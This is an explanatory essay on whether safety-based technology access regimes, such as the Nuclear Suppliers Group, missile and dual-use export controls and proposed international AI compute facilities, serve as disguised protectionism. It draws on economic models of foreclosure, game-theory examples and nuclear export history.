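# Safety controls as disguised protectionism: export regimes, WTO security disputes and access to AI computing

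## What the charge of disguised protectionism means

Disguised protectionism is a restriction that a government or supplier justifies on safety or security grounds but whose main effect or purpose is to shield incumbents from competition. An incumbent is a firm or state that already has the technology and would lose sales, market share or power if others obtained it. The charge is most common with dual-use technology, which has both civilian and military or otherwise dangerous uses, because a government that refuses to share it can nearly always point to a danger.

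On 12 June 2026 the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, ordered the AI company Anthropic to stop exporting its Mythos and Fable models or giving foreign nationals access to them, for fear that military intelligence services in China, Russia or elsewhere would use them, according to a letter seen by Reuters (*US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, The Straits Times, 2026). The administration had already fallen out with the company over military uses of its models, and *Is Trump using national security as excuse to punish Anthropic?* (Combs, 2026) raised the possibility that the order was a punishment. Using national security as a pretext to punish a domestic critic would not be protectionism, though. Indian critics made the charge of disguised protectionism in the early 1990s, when Washington, citing missile proliferation, pressed Russia to drop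 a sale of rocket-engine technology to India. They said the US wanted to keep a cheap competitor out of the satellite-launch business.

### How a technology access regime works

A technology access regime is a set of rules by which states or suppliers decide who may obtain a sensitive technology and on what conditions. Export controls start from a control list, which names the items that need permission. A company that wants to sell a listed item abroad applies to its own government for a licence, and officials consider the buyer, the declared use and the chance that the item will be passed on to someone else. If they approve the sale, they usually attach conditions. According to *Nuclear Suppliers Group*, a profile by the American non-profit NTI, the conditions in nuclear trade include a formal assurance that the goods will not go into an explosive device, physical protection against theft,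 and the supplier's consent before the buyer passes certain items on.

A denial is an official refusal of an export licence, a service or permission to run a computing job. In the better-organised regimes, members notify one another of their denials, and under a no-undercut rule each agrees not to sell what another member has refused to sell without first consulting that member. They do this because a refusal achieves little if the buyer can place the same order in another country. But sellers who share a list of refused customers and confer before competing for them are also doing much of what a cartel does. A cartel is a group of sellers that coordinate to restrict supply for their own commercial gain, so the two differ in purpose, which outsiders cannot observe.

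Three such regimes and one treaty clause matter most for the charge.

- The Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG), which first met in 1975 and now has 48 members, coordinates exports of nuclear material, equipment and related dual-use goods. Since the early 1990s its members have made significant new supplies to states without nuclear weapons conditional on inspection of all their nuclear activities by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA).
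- The Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR), which dates from 1987 and has 35 members, covers missiles and drones able to deliver weapons of mass destruction, along with their components. No treaty on missile transfers stands behind it, so a refused buyer cannot appeal to any wider body of agreed law.
- The Wassenaar Arrangement replaced the West's Cold War embargo committee in 1996 and has 42 members. They exchange information about exports of conventional weapons and a broad range of dual-use goods, while each government decides its own licences.
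- Article XXI of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), which the World Trade Organization (WTO) administers, is an exception to trade rules: it lets a state break its trade commitments to protect its essential security interests. Governments have long disputed whether the exception is self-judging, meaning that only the state that invokes it may assess its use and no tribunal can review it.

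*Multilateral export controls*, a paper from the Elcano Royal Institute, a Spanish think tank, describes the three supplier regimes as informal agreements that have no courts and take every decision by consensus. It reports that critics in the Global South call them a cartel that defends industry interests. Elcano rejects this as unfair and contradicted by the facts, but it also describes the regimes' main goal as balancing legitimate commercial interests with common security concerns, so commerce has always been part of their purpose. Some members have also supported the complaint. In 2022 a Chinese-sponsored resolution at the UN General Assembly, which deplored "undue restrictions" on peaceful exports to developing countries, won 88 votes, including those of Russia and South Africa, which both belong to all three regimes. Elcano adds that some members back criticism of regimes they have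 not joined but keep quiet about the ones they have, so those who make the charge have interests too.

### Four explanations of a denial

Officials say a control addresses a real hazard, in that the item could contribute to the harm they name and withholding it makes that harm less likely. Iraq is the standard example. It had renounced nuclear weapons under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) but pursued a secret weapons programme, largely by buying dual-use goods that the supplier guidelines of the time did not cover. Members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) wrote their dual-use list in 1992 in response.

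Rivalry between states is a different reason to refuse an export. The government wants to stay ahead of another power, so it may block an item that is harmless on its own because the item would make its rival stronger.

A refusal is commercial protection when it preserves a firm's sales or market share and somebody intended that effect. The firm may have lobbied for the refusal, or officials may regard the health of a national industry as part of their job.

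Officials can be too cautious even when nobody benefits. An official who licenses a machine that later turns up in a weapons plant will have to answer for it, but one who refuses a harmless sale seldom hears about it again. Officials therefore refuse too much even if they have no interest in anybody's market share. Anthropic's public complaint about the June order was about this kind of overcaution. The Straits Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, which carried Bloomberg's account, reports that the company called the order disproportionate and argued that the same standard, if applied to everyone, would halt new releases across the industry.

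More than one of these explanations can be true at once, and arguments about denials most often go wrong by assuming otherwise. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) cites nuclear technology and cryptography as fields in which national security and industrial advantage together justified strict controls on transfers. Ministries in the same government may also support a refusal for different reasons, with the defence ministry worried about the weapon and the trade ministry thinking of the exporter. The June order followed an American company's warning to senior officials about a way around the models' safeguards, according to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* (2026). Such a warning can be accurate and also serve the company's interests.

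Proof that a refused item is dangerous can reduce the suspicion of a commercial motive without removing it. Suppose, purely for illustration, that 50 of 100 licence applications concern dangerous items and that officials want to shield a domestic seller in 20 of the 100. If the two facts are unrelated, 10 applications fall into both groups. Officials refuse an application when either condition holds, so they refuse 60, and a commercial motive is present in 20 of those, or one in three. If someone then proves that a particular refused item was dangerous, it must be one of the 50 dangerous ones, 10 of which also involved a commercial motive. The chance of a commercial motive therefore falls to one in five, the same as before the refusal.

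Proof that a refused item was harmless is also weaker evidence of protectionism than it looks, because rivalry and overcaution lead officials to refuse harmless items too. The count above leaves out both motives. Every harmless item refused in it was one that officials wanted to keep from a competitor, so proof of harmlessness would settle the case against them. A critic who shows that a refused component could never have gone into a bomb has ruled out one explanation, but protectionism, rivalry and overcaution all remain possible.

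A decision can also have a protectionist effect without a protectionist purpose. A sincere refusal by officials who have never heard of the local manufacturer may give that manufacturer the whole market. Such a case can count as disguised protectionism, since the definition covers effect as well as purpose. It needs a different remedy, however, because dismissing a biased official would not change a rule that happens to favour existing firms.

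### Protecting firms and protecting states

People who make the charge often use "incumbent" to mean both a company that could lose customers and a state that could lose its lead. Evidence that a control protects the company is not evidence that it protects the state, or the reverse. The June order cut Anthropic, an American company, off from its foreign customers. Anthropic could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it switched the models off for everyone. If the order protected anything beyond public safety, it more likely protected the American state's lead over its rivals than Anthropic's revenue. It might still have helped another American developer, but that claim would need its own evidence, such as a record of lobbying or a customer who switched to that developer.

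A government gains almost no military power by refusing to license a satellite part to a close ally whose launch company undercuts a domestic one. A pattern of refusals aimed at cheaper competitors in friendly countries would therefore suggest that the government is protecting its firms. Refusals to military rivals, even when the government's own exporters lose heavily, suggest a concern with military power.

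Commercial and national interests are harder to separate in AI because the leading firms are based in the leading states. Abecassis and colleagues estimate that the United States controls about 75% of the world's AI computing capacity, China 15% and the European Union 5%. They list both commercial and political ways in which leading states could exploit those that depend on them: data theft, service cut-offs, withheld capabilities and worse terms of trade. The distinction still matters for remedies, because excluding company employees from a licensing panel removes one conflict of interest but does not change its members' national loyalties.

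### The proposal for a shared AI compute facility

A shared AI compute facility is a proposed computing centre, owned or run by several states, that would give them access to AI computing under a global limit. No such facility exists, no group of governments has agreed to the limit, and most published designs contain only part of the idea. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), international schemes for controlling computing power "remain at the conceptual or early negotiation stage" and rely on monitoring technology that is not yet good enough. In September 2026, leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of advanced AI and a possible international oversight body, as Stanciuc reported in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (2026), though an oversight body is different from a shared computing centre.

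The part of the idea that involves sharing machines has a long history. Researchers speak of a "CERN for AI", after the European physics laboratory whose member states pooled money for equipment that none of them would have built alone. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) describes versions that range from lending computing time to any large research project to training the most advanced models jointly. Abecassis and colleagues want middle-sized economies to pool their computing capacity, with no global limit, so that they need not depend on American or Chinese systems. Europe already does some of this through the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking, which pools publicly owned supercomputers and has opened part of their capacity to AI users. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (2026) cites it as evidence that large-scale public computing is no longer hypothetical.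 Seven European states have also launched a non-profit laboratory, the European Future AI Initiative, and are considering a contribution of 100 million hours of processor time a year for five years, according to Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle : sept pays européens lancent le laboratoire EFAI*. The laboratory, whose founding partners include the chipmaker AMD, will choose the projects and divide the computing time among them, so some applicants will be refused even without a global limit.

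The limit comes from people who fear that very large AI systems could escape human control. They usually state it in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations in a training run. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposed a single international institution with the exclusive right to train models above a threshold, suggesting 10^24 FLOP. A footnote added a "compute bank" that outsiders could use remotely while its operators monitored their use, which is about as close as the literature comes to a shared facility under a global limit. *Taking control* (Miotti, 2023) set out three tiers: a ban at the top except inside the joint institution, regulation in the middle, and freedom below.

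The most detailed draft is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in the United States. They would ban training above 10^24 FLOP, require approval and monitoring between 10^22 and 10^24, and leave smaller runs alone. They put the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 at about 4 × 10^24, which is above the proposed limit. They would also allow clusters with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, only in monitored facilities. If each chip manages some 10^15 operations a second in practice, 16 of them need about a week to reach the lower threshold and about two years to reach the upper one, so serious work in the middle band would have to happen in those facilities. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will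 for such an agreement does not exist.

Access to AI computing is the main reason a state that lags behind in AI would accept a limit that stops it from catching up. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes letting only countries that submit to international safeguards import the most advanced chips, and Scher and colleagues offer "access to AI infrastructure for allowed use" as an inducement to join. Hausenloy and colleagues add a voice in decisions and a share of the scientific results for states that would otherwise be left out. These trades are worth making only if the other party delivers. A state that gives up the right to build its own large cluster, and then finds the shared one closed to its projects, is worse off than if it had never signed. It is also worse off than an importer refused by one NSG member, since the importer can at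 least try a supplier outside the group.

What happens at a computing facility depends on who gets to use it. Switching the machines off would be the simplest way to enforce a limit, but it would also stop every harmless use. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes how to let permitted activities continue on monitored machines and block the rest. Workload screening does this by checking a proposed computing job against the rules on permitted jobs, before or while it runs. A user declares who they are, what they want to train or run, and how many operations it will take. A screener compares the declaration with the rules and approves or refuses the job. During the run, cameras, inspectors and measurements of power use and network traffic help show whether the chips are doing what the user declared. The screener can also check by repeating part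 of the computation afterwards. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) catalogues these methods, with a power cut as the last resort. Of the eight proposed agreements it compares, four would require an authority's approval before training starts.

Some safety tests are close to arithmetic. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) propose building caps on operations into the chips themselves, which would leave little room for favouritism. Other tests require judgement. Scher and colleagues want inspectors to confirm that mid-sized training runs use only approved methods, perhaps from a whitelist, and show no sign of new algorithms. Someone would then have to decide whether an unfamiliar method is a dangerous advance or just a better product than the incumbents have. Operators would also sometimes refuse safe jobs because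 they lacked capacity, and an applicant might struggle to tell such a refusal from one made on safety grounds.

The people deciding would not be neutral by default either. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) warns that, with the United States and China competing to lead in AI, states would have strong incentives to misuse any access they gained by overseeing computing providers. In the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues, the governing council starts with two members, the United States and China.

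## How a safety denial can profit an incumbent

A council of the United States and China could use safety rules to shield its members' companies, but it would have a reason to do so only if those companies gained from turning customers away. Usually they don't, because a seller that refuses an order loses the revenue. Anyone who alleges disguised protectionism therefore has to explain where the profit comes from.

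### Why a refusal usually costs the seller money

A commercial cartel fixes prices, limits output or divides up the market, and its customers keep buying at higher prices. Suppose the members together sell 100 machines at 10 each, and each machine costs 6 to make, so they make a profit of 400. If they agree to make only 80 and the scarcity raises the price to 12, their profit rises to 480.

Refusing a particular buyer does not raise the price for the others, because demand falls along with supply. If one customer wanted 10 of the 100 machines and the suppliers turned it away on safety grounds, they would lose a profit of 40 and the other customers would pay no more than before. A technology access regime whose members only refused sales would therefore be a very poor cartel. It would look more like an ordinary one if the members also agreed on prices or shared out the customers they approved.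 *The arms trade and arms control* (Levine and Smith, 1995) models a scheme in which arms suppliers openly form a cartel and tax their exports, but the proceeds go to the countries that buy the arms.

Any gain from a refusal has to come from foreclosure, which means withholding an input so that a customer cannot become a competitor. Krattenmaker and Salop's *Exclusion and Antitrust* gives an example. In 1914 the American aluminium producer Alcoa allegedly made contracts that barred several electric utilities from supplying power to rival aluminium makers. Alcoa bought no electricity under these contracts. It wanted to raise its rivals' costs so that it could charge more for its own metal.

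### Raising a rival's costs

Foreclosure can be profitable even if the rival survives. *Raising Rivals' Costs* (Salop and Scheffman, 1983) compares this kind of conduct with predatory pricing, in which a large firm cuts its prices until its competitors give up. Predatory pricing loses the firm money immediately, for a later gain that may never come. If the firm can raise its competitors' costs instead, they quickly cut their output, and it can raise its price or take some of their customers straight away. The paper's examples include a mandatory product standard that excludes rivals and costs the large firm almost nothing, and a retailer that may have persuaded suppliers to stop serving a smaller shop.

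In a simple model, one large firm serves whatever demand many small firms leave over. When the small firms' costs rise, they produce less, and the large firm can charge more for the same output. It gains if its price rises by more than its own average cost does. In a technology denial, the cost to the firm is mainly the lost sale. If customers can easily do without the product or buy something else, the price rises little, and handicapping a rival earns the firm little or nothing.

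Liebeler, replying to Krattenmaker and Salop, stressed that American courts had stopped accepting injury to a competitor as proof of injury to competition. The same caution applies to export denials, because a refused buyer's losses do not show that anyone else made money.

A company that wants its rival refused needs a government to do it, and the government needs a respectable reason. *Bootleggers and Baptists* (Yandle, 1983) explains how commercial interest and a respectable reason can support the same rule. The title refers to American laws that closed bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists campaigned for these laws on moral grounds, and bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, supported them because the laws shut down the legal competition. The bootleggers did not need to persuade anyone, because the Baptists, who could be entirely sincere, were already making the moral case.

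Yandle returned to the theory in *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect* (1999) and argued that bootleggers care more about the details of a rule than about its principle. They want the shops closed on Sundays but would not support a ban on Sunday drinking. His favourite example is the 1977 Clean Air Act, which required costly exhaust scrubbers at every new coal-fired power plant, even those that burned clean coal. Most environmental groups celebrated, and so did interests tied to high-sulphur coal in the eastern United States, whose western competitors sold cleaner coal.

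Sykes (1999), in *Regulatory Protectionism and the Law of International Trade*, defines regulatory protectionism as a cost disadvantage that a rule imposes on foreign firms, intentionally or not, either by discriminating against them or by burdening them more than its genuine purpose requires. He imagines a government that makes foreign sellers pay someone to sit on a flagpole for an hour and cluck like a chicken for every unit they import. The rule protects domestic firms as much as a tariff equal to the clucker's wage, but the tariff would raise revenue, while the rule wastes an hour of someone's work. A refused buyer that spends years reinventing a technology other countries already have wastes resources in much the same way.

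Sykes thinks politicians are tempted by such rules when trade agreements limit their use of tariffs and other tools they would prefer. Denying a competitor technology may also have an attraction that a tariff lacks, because a tariff protects a company only in its home market, while a competitor without a key component is at a disadvantage everywhere.

### One sale and two suppliers

In a hypothetical case, suppliers A and B can each make a component that a foreign buyer wants. Whichever supplier makes the sale earns a profit of 40 now. The buyer uses the component to build up its own industry and, from the end of year 5, permanently takes business worth 10 a year from the two suppliers. At a discount rate of 10%, that loss is worth 100 at the end of year 4, one year before it starts, and 100 ÷ 1.1⁴, or 68.3, today.

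Suppose A and B share the loss equally, at 34.2 each. If A sells and B does not, A gains 40 and loses 34.2, a net gain of 5.8, while B loses 34.2. If both offer the component at the same price, each has an even chance of winning the order and can expect 20 minus 34.2, a loss of 14.2.

| | B refuses | B offers to sell |
|---|---|---|
| **A refuses** | A: 0, B: 0 | A: −34.2, B: 5.8 |
| **A offers to sell** | A: 5.8, B: −34.2 | A: −14.2, B: −14.2 |

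A does better by offering to sell whatever B does. If B refuses, A gains 5.8 by offering and nothing by refusing. If B offers, A loses 14.2 by offering and 34.2 by refusing. B is in the same position, so both offer, and together they end up 28.3 worse off than if both had refused. A joint refusal would cost them 40 and save them 68.3, but neither will refuse unless it expects the other to do the same. They need a pact and a way to detect and punish a member that breaks it.

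Real companies face this problem when they license technology. Fosfuri (2006) describes a trade-off between the licence fees and the profit a company loses to a new competitor, and argues that companies license more aggressively when several hold competing technologies. Arora and Fosfuri (2003), in *Licensing the market for technology*, find in their model that each incumbent may profit from licensing even though the incumbents together might earn more if none did. Flamm (1998), in *An Economic Strategy to Control Arms Proliferation*, gives the example of an American arms contractor that licenses technology to Japan for $800 million after taxpayers have spent $4 billion on it. The contractor presumably expects to lose less than $800 million to future Japanese competition, and it has no reason to count other American companies' losses.

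The case for a pact depends on the number of suppliers and the discount rate. A single supplier would bear the whole loss of 68.3 itself and would refuse without a pact. Single suppliers may be common in advanced weapons. Flamm cites a Pentagon forecast that, for 48% of the world's arms deliveries from 1994 to 2000, the United States would be the only source of the system the customer was likely to want. It would compete with foreign producers for just 11%. With two suppliers, a pact is necessary and profitable only at discount rates between about 9% and 14.5%. Below that range, each supplier would refuse on its own, because even half the loss would exceed 40. Above it, the whole loss is worth less than 40, so the suppliers should sell.

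Refusal also fails if a third supplier outside the pact fills the order, because A and B then lose both the sale and the later business. The buyer might also learn to make the component itself. Levine, Mouzakis and Smith (2000) point out in *Arms export controls and emerging domestic producers* that an embargo raises the effective price of imports and so makes domestic production more attractive. If refusal only delays the buyer's entry by five years, it saves A and B 25.9, less than the 40 they gave up. The delay would have to last more than nine years to be worth it. But refusal can also pay if it only raises the buyer's costs, as Salop and Scheffman's theory suggests. If the buyer enters on time but its higher costs mean it takes only 4 a year from A and B instead of 10, refusal saves them 41.0, just enough to cover the lost sale.

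### The same game with a security harm

Now suppose the buyer will never compete with anyone but will put the component into weapons, and from the end of year 5 the home governments of A and B will each have to spend 5 a year more on defence. If each government counts its own supplier's profit as a national gain, every number in the table stays the same. Each country has an incentive to sell, though both are better off if neither does, so they need a pact.

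This is a plausible way to describe arms exports. Flamm reports that supporters of the American F-22 fighter justified it partly by the "grey threat", the advanced European aircraft that allied governments were likely to sell abroad to reduce unit costs. He thought the United States was in "an indirect arms race with itself" because so much of the technology in the European aircraft had come from American programmes.

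The economists Paul Levine and Ron Smith developed a theory of coordinated arms supply along these lines. In *The arms trade game* (2000), they compare arrangements that range from unrestricted trade to a common defence policy. Smith and Udis (2001), in *New Challenges to Arms Export Control*, explain that export controls combine two problems. Security is a public good, so every member benefits from it whether or not it has given up any sales. Controls are also vulnerable to cheating, as cartels are, because all the suppliers want supply restricted but each does best if it can cheat without being caught. Whether cooperation lasts depends on the payoffs, how much the members care about the future, how well they can monitor one another, whether they can credibly threaten cheats, and who moves first. Levine, Mouzakis and Smith call coordinated export regulation a "producer cartel".

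An outsider therefore cannot infer suppliers' motives from the existence of a pact between them. If they share lists of refused customers and confer before selling, that shows only that each of them was tempted to sell.

Motives can also combine so that the question "what was the real reason?" has no answer. Suppose that 5 of the 10 a year is lost business and the other 5 is extra defence spending. Each part is worth 34.2 today, less than the 40 from the sale, so neither would justify a refusal by itself, but together they do. A critic could truthfully say that the suppliers would have sold if they had no commercial interest in refusing, and an official could truthfully say that they would have sold if there had been no danger.

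Safety refusals and foreclosure differ in who else gains. If a refusal really keeps a weapon out of a region, the buyer's neighbours are safer, including those that belong to no regime. The buyer itself might benefit if the suppliers refuse its rivals too, because controls can steady a regional arms race. *Arms export controls and proliferation* (Smith and Levine, 2000) notes this effect, but adds that controls can also increase the incentive to proliferate when buyers can develop their own weapons. Foreclosure benefits only the companies already in the market, and their customers pay more. Support from countries with nothing to sell is therefore modest evidence that a control is about safety, although such countries may also be following a powerful ally.

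### Five indicators

Distinguishing foreclosure from safety requires evidence of how suppliers use their pact. The table lists five things to examine, and the next three sections use the histories of nuclear, missile and dual-use controls as test cases.

| Indicator | If the members fear a danger | If the members want foreclosure |
|---|---|---|
| What the controls cover | Dangerous items, even those with hardly any market | Valuable items, even those with hardly any danger |
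| Whom the members refuse | Likely weapon builders, even if they could never compete | Likely competitors, even if they are trusted allies |
| Whether members restrict themselves | Members accept comparable limits or pay to reduce the danger | Newcomers face the limits and established holders are exempt |
| When the rules loosen | When the danger falls, or refusal stops working | When the buyer will remain a customer |
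| What the refuser offers instead | Any safe substitute, including another seller's | Its own product, on terms that keep the buyer dependent |

Coverage is the easiest indicator to check, because control lists are often public. But more dangerous items also tend to be more valuable. A more precise machine tool makes better weapon parts and better car engines, and it sells for more. The useful comparisons are therefore between cheap but dangerous items, such as some chemicals, and expensive but harmless ones, such as some instruments. Sykes (2017), in *Regulatory Consistency Requirements in International Trade*, is sceptical even of these. He argues that comparing a government's rules across products and industries is largely unhelpful for identifying protectionism. Gaps in a list are especially hard to interpret. Smith and Udis observe that by the time anyone recognises a technology's military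 use, companies may have built a large civilian business in it, which makes controls harder to introduce. An item may therefore be missing because exporters lobbied to sell it, which is the opposite of foreclosure. A control on a harmless item might also come from rivalry between states, with no company behind it.

The identity of the refused buyers is more informative, because a refused buyer would have become either a threat or a competitor. Often, though, the same country could become both, since the engineers and factories that can build a satellite launcher can also build a long-range missile. Refusing such a country fits both the safety and the commercial explanation, so it cannot help to choose between them. Refusals to friendly states are better evidence. *Arms export controls and the proliferation of military technology* (2010) describes how the United States denied Australia electronic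 self-protection technology for fighter aircraft, and how the denial spurred Australia to work on a substitute. Washington presumably did not expect an Australian attack, but an official could still have worried that the technology would leak, or have wanted to keep an edge over every other air force. The case therefore weakens the simplest safety explanation without establishing a commercial one.

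Self-restraint is evidence of sincerity if it is expensive. In the 1990s the US government bought 21 MiG-29 fighters from Moldova, according to Smith and Udis, to stop Iran from getting them. This looks like strong evidence of fear, because Washington was not competing with Iran to sell anything. Alcoa's alleged contracts with the utilities also kept an input from a buyer, but Alcoa would have profited from its rivals' higher costs. Restraint can also be profitable. Yandle describes how the timber company Weyerhaeuser restricted logging on 320,000 acres of its own land to protect the northern spotted owl, while similar rules closed more than five million acres of federal forest. Timber prices soared, and the company's quarterly profit rose by 81%. So when members accept a limit, one also has to ask whether it costs them more than it costs their competitors.

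A government that waives a safety rule for a lucrative contract shows that it cares about money, but a supplier bent on foreclosure would have refused the sale. Such exceptions are therefore poor evidence of protectionism, though they attract the most outrage and critics often treat them as proof. In the worked example, the waiver is one supplier giving in to the temptation to take the 40, which can happen whether the harm it ignores is commercial or military. Flamm records that in 1995 American policy on conventional arms transfers formally made the effect on domestic industry a consideration, and he describes a growing assumption that if somebody is going to sell a weapon, it might as well be the United States. That assumption can undermine a control, but it does not protect anyone from new competitors. It is more suspicious when members relax the rules for buyers who want finished goods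 but keep them strict for equally risky buyers who want to manufacture, though the ability to manufacture may be the more dangerous thing to sell. Timing also helps in judging motives, since a sincere government would loosen rules after a threat has receded or after outside suppliers have begun to sell the same item.

The refuser's own offer is the hardest indicator to interpret. A company that will not sell its machinery but will sell what the machinery makes keeps a customer and avoids a competitor, which is the purpose of foreclosure. But a government worried about weapons would often recommend the same arrangement, because it gives the buyer the civilian benefit without the dangerous capability. The interpretation therefore depends on the terms. If the refuser charges the going price, guarantees supply and accepts the buyer going to another safe seller, it is hard to see what it gains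 beyond safety. If it charges far more, can cut the buyer off at will, or also objects to a competitor's finished product that carries no greater risk, safety does not explain the terms. A high price alone proves little, because a seller with no nearby competition can charge one even if it never wanted the refusal.

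## Nuclear supply conditions and the Nuclear Suppliers Group

Nuclear trade offers the longest record for testing the five indicators. Suppliers first coordinated their refusals in 1975, and historians can now check critics' suspicions against what officials wrote in private.

On 18 May 1974 India exploded a nuclear device made with Canadian and American technology that it had acquired for peaceful purposes. The NPT already required its parties to put nuclear exports to states without nuclear weapons under IAEA inspection, and a panel of exporters, the Zangger Committee, had begun to list the goods covered. But neither India nor France, one of the main exporters, had joined the treaty. The United States therefore wanted a forum with no formal link to the NPT, and invited Britain, Canada, France, Japan, the Soviet Union and West Germany to talks in London. The group that emerged, the NSG,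 was nicknamed the London Club in its early years.

### From London to Warsaw

Stewart (2025), in *Finally a functional regime*, argues from British government files that the founders left the group incomplete. They soon agreed on a list of nuclear items whose export would require inspection, but not on full-scope safeguards, which means inspection of all the buyer's nuclear activities and not just the imported item. Britain, Canada and the United States wanted to make full-scope safeguards a condition of every sale, but France, which thought the NPT discriminatory, refused. Fifteen governments published guidelines without the condition in February 1978. By then the full group had already stopped meeting, and it did not meet again until March 1991.

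Pakistan took advantage of this interval. In 1976 Britain learned that Pakistan might be buying inverters, devices that change the frequency of an electric current. Many factories use them, but certain high-frequency models drive the centrifuges that enrich uranium. The group's members had put off serious discussion of such dual-use goods, so inverters were not on the list. British officials had no meeting where they could raise the problem, so they had to approach the other manufacturing countries separately. In October 1978 an official at Britain's Department of Trade accepted an export control as the only practicable way to stop a sale, despite his misgivings about the effect on ordinary trade.

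The discovery of Iraq's secret weapons programme revived the group, and France's decision to join the NPT removed the main obstacle to agreement. In Warsaw in April 1992, the members adopted the full-scope condition and the dual-use list, and agreed to notify one another of denials.

### How the group controls a sale

The guidelines now have two parts. Part 1 covers items made specially for nuclear use, such as reactors, fuel plants and heavy water. These items are on the Trigger List, named because exporting one triggers a requirement for inspection. A buyer without nuclear weapons needs full-scope safeguards and must give assurances about peaceful use, theft and resale. Even then, under a 1994 rule, the supplier should refuse unless it is satisfied that the sale would not contribute to proliferation.

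Part 2 covers dual-use goods, such as machine tools and lasers. According to the Arms Control Association's *The Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) at a Glance*, these need inspection only at the facility that receives them. Under the Nuclear Suppliers Group's *Guidelines for Transfers of Nuclear-Related Dual-Use Equipment, Materials, Software, and Related Technology*, officials should also consider whether the buyer has engaged in clandestine procurement and whether a government has refused it before, so one refusal makes another more likely. Since 2004 members have also been able to block unlisted goods that they suspect are destined for a weapons programme.

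Each government in the Nuclear Suppliers Group decides its own licences, and the group changes its rules only by consensus. Under the group's no-undercut rule, a denial notice for a dual-use export covers any essentially identical sale to the same buyer, and the refusing government reviews the notice after three years. Pretorius (2013) explains in *Nuclear Politics of Denial* that the rule's commercial purpose is to make all suppliers share the loss of market access. The rule does not forbid undercutting, but another member must consult the refusing government before making the sale and must tell the other members.

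### Why enrichment has its own rules

Enrichment raises the proportion of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction, and reprocessing extracts plutonium from used fuel. Both processes can produce material for a power station or a bomb. Natural uranium contains about 0.7% uranium-235, reactor fuel typically about 4% and weapon material about 90%.

Reactor fuel is much closer to weapon material than those percentages make it look. Engineers measure the effort of enrichment in separative work units. A plant whose waste contains 0.25% uranium-235 needs 195 kg of natural uranium and 208 units of work to make 1 kg of weapon material. Enriching that uranium to 4% takes about 140 of the 208 units and yields 24 kg of reactor fuel. Turning the fuel into weapon material takes only the remaining 68 units, so a country that makes its own reactor fuel has already done about two-thirds of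 the work.

The 1978 guidelines nevertheless asked suppliers only to "exercise restraint" in such sales and to have buyers agree not to enrich above 20% without the supplier's consent. The Pakistani scientist A.Q. Khan had taken centrifuge designs from the European enrichment company Urenco, and in 2004 governments learned how far he had spread the technology. President George W. Bush proposed that the group refuse enrichment and reprocessing equipment to every state that did not already have full-scale, functioning plants. Most members rejected this. After four years of deadlock the United States accepted a list of criteria instead, and the group adopted the final text in 2011.

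A buyer must now be a party to the NPT in full compliance with it, as the International Panel on Fissile Materials noted in *New Nuclear Suppliers Group guidelines for the export of sensitive technologies* (2011) when the rules appeared. It must also satisfy tests of its safeguards record, export controls, physical protection and safety. A buyer that passes them all still gets enrichment equipment only as a "black box", which it can run but not copy. The IAEA's *Communication received from the Permanent Mission of the Republic of Korea* (2016), which reproduces the guidelines, applies this condition to any technology that had produced enriched uranium on a significant scale by the end of 2008. Partners in a joint enrichment enterprise may still share the know-how with one another.

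The hardest issue was the Additional Protocol, a voluntary agreement that lets inspectors visit sites a state has not declared. Brazil, Argentina and South Africa opposed making it a condition of supply. In 2008 Brazil and Argentina dropped their objection after obtaining wording that accepted their joint inspection agency as a substitute. South Africa, which had concluded its own protocol in 2002, then complained that the group was excusing two of its members from a rule that applied to everyone else. The 2011 text still lets suppliers accept a regional arrangement while a protocol is pending, but it no longer directly requires the buyer to have a protocol.

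### The case for calling it a cartel

Some of the best evidence for the charge comes from the group's founders. They met in secret, and they moved to publish their guidelines partly because press leaks had exposed them to criticism. Stewart found that some were anxious not to look like a cartel, both in the 1970s and when the group met again in the 1990s. French officials resisted another meeting in 1978 because it would revive outsiders' feeling that the suppliers were ganging up on them. In 1981 Britain took a proposal on centrifuge parts to the Zangger Committee instead of the suppliers' group, partly because developing countries would find it harder to attack that committee as a club of nuclear haves.

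The founders also chose who joined them. They left out Australia in 1975 because inviting one country because of its uranium would have meant inviting South Africa, Niger and Gabon too. They discussed inviting customer countries, perhaps including India and Pakistan, but made no decision. Their guidelines covered exports to states without nuclear weapons. Britain's aims for the talks included protecting its own status as a nuclear-weapon state and avoiding unnecessary burdens on its nuclear industry.

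The legal argument against these conditions rests on Article IV of the NPT. States that renounced nuclear weapons received, in return, recognition of their "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy and a right to take part in the "fullest possible exchange" of equipment and information. Critics say that a smaller group of sellers then added conditions that the treaty does not contain, without involving the buyers who had to meet them.

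The Non-Aligned Movement, made up mainly of developing countries, has repeatedly objected to conditions on nuclear supply. Its 1995 summit complained of "ad-hoc export control regimes" that might impede development. In 2009 it told the IAEA's Board of Governors that it rejected attempts to discourage any peaceful nuclear technology because of its "alleged 'sensitivity'". At the 2010 NPT Review Conference it denied that Article IV allowed any conditions on peaceful use. Iran, a member of the movement, bases its claim to enrich uranium on the same article. The Nuclear Suppliers Group's 2011 criteria exclude any state from which the IAEA's board still demands corrective steps. This ruled out Iran, which the board had found in 2005 to be in breach of its safeguards agreement.

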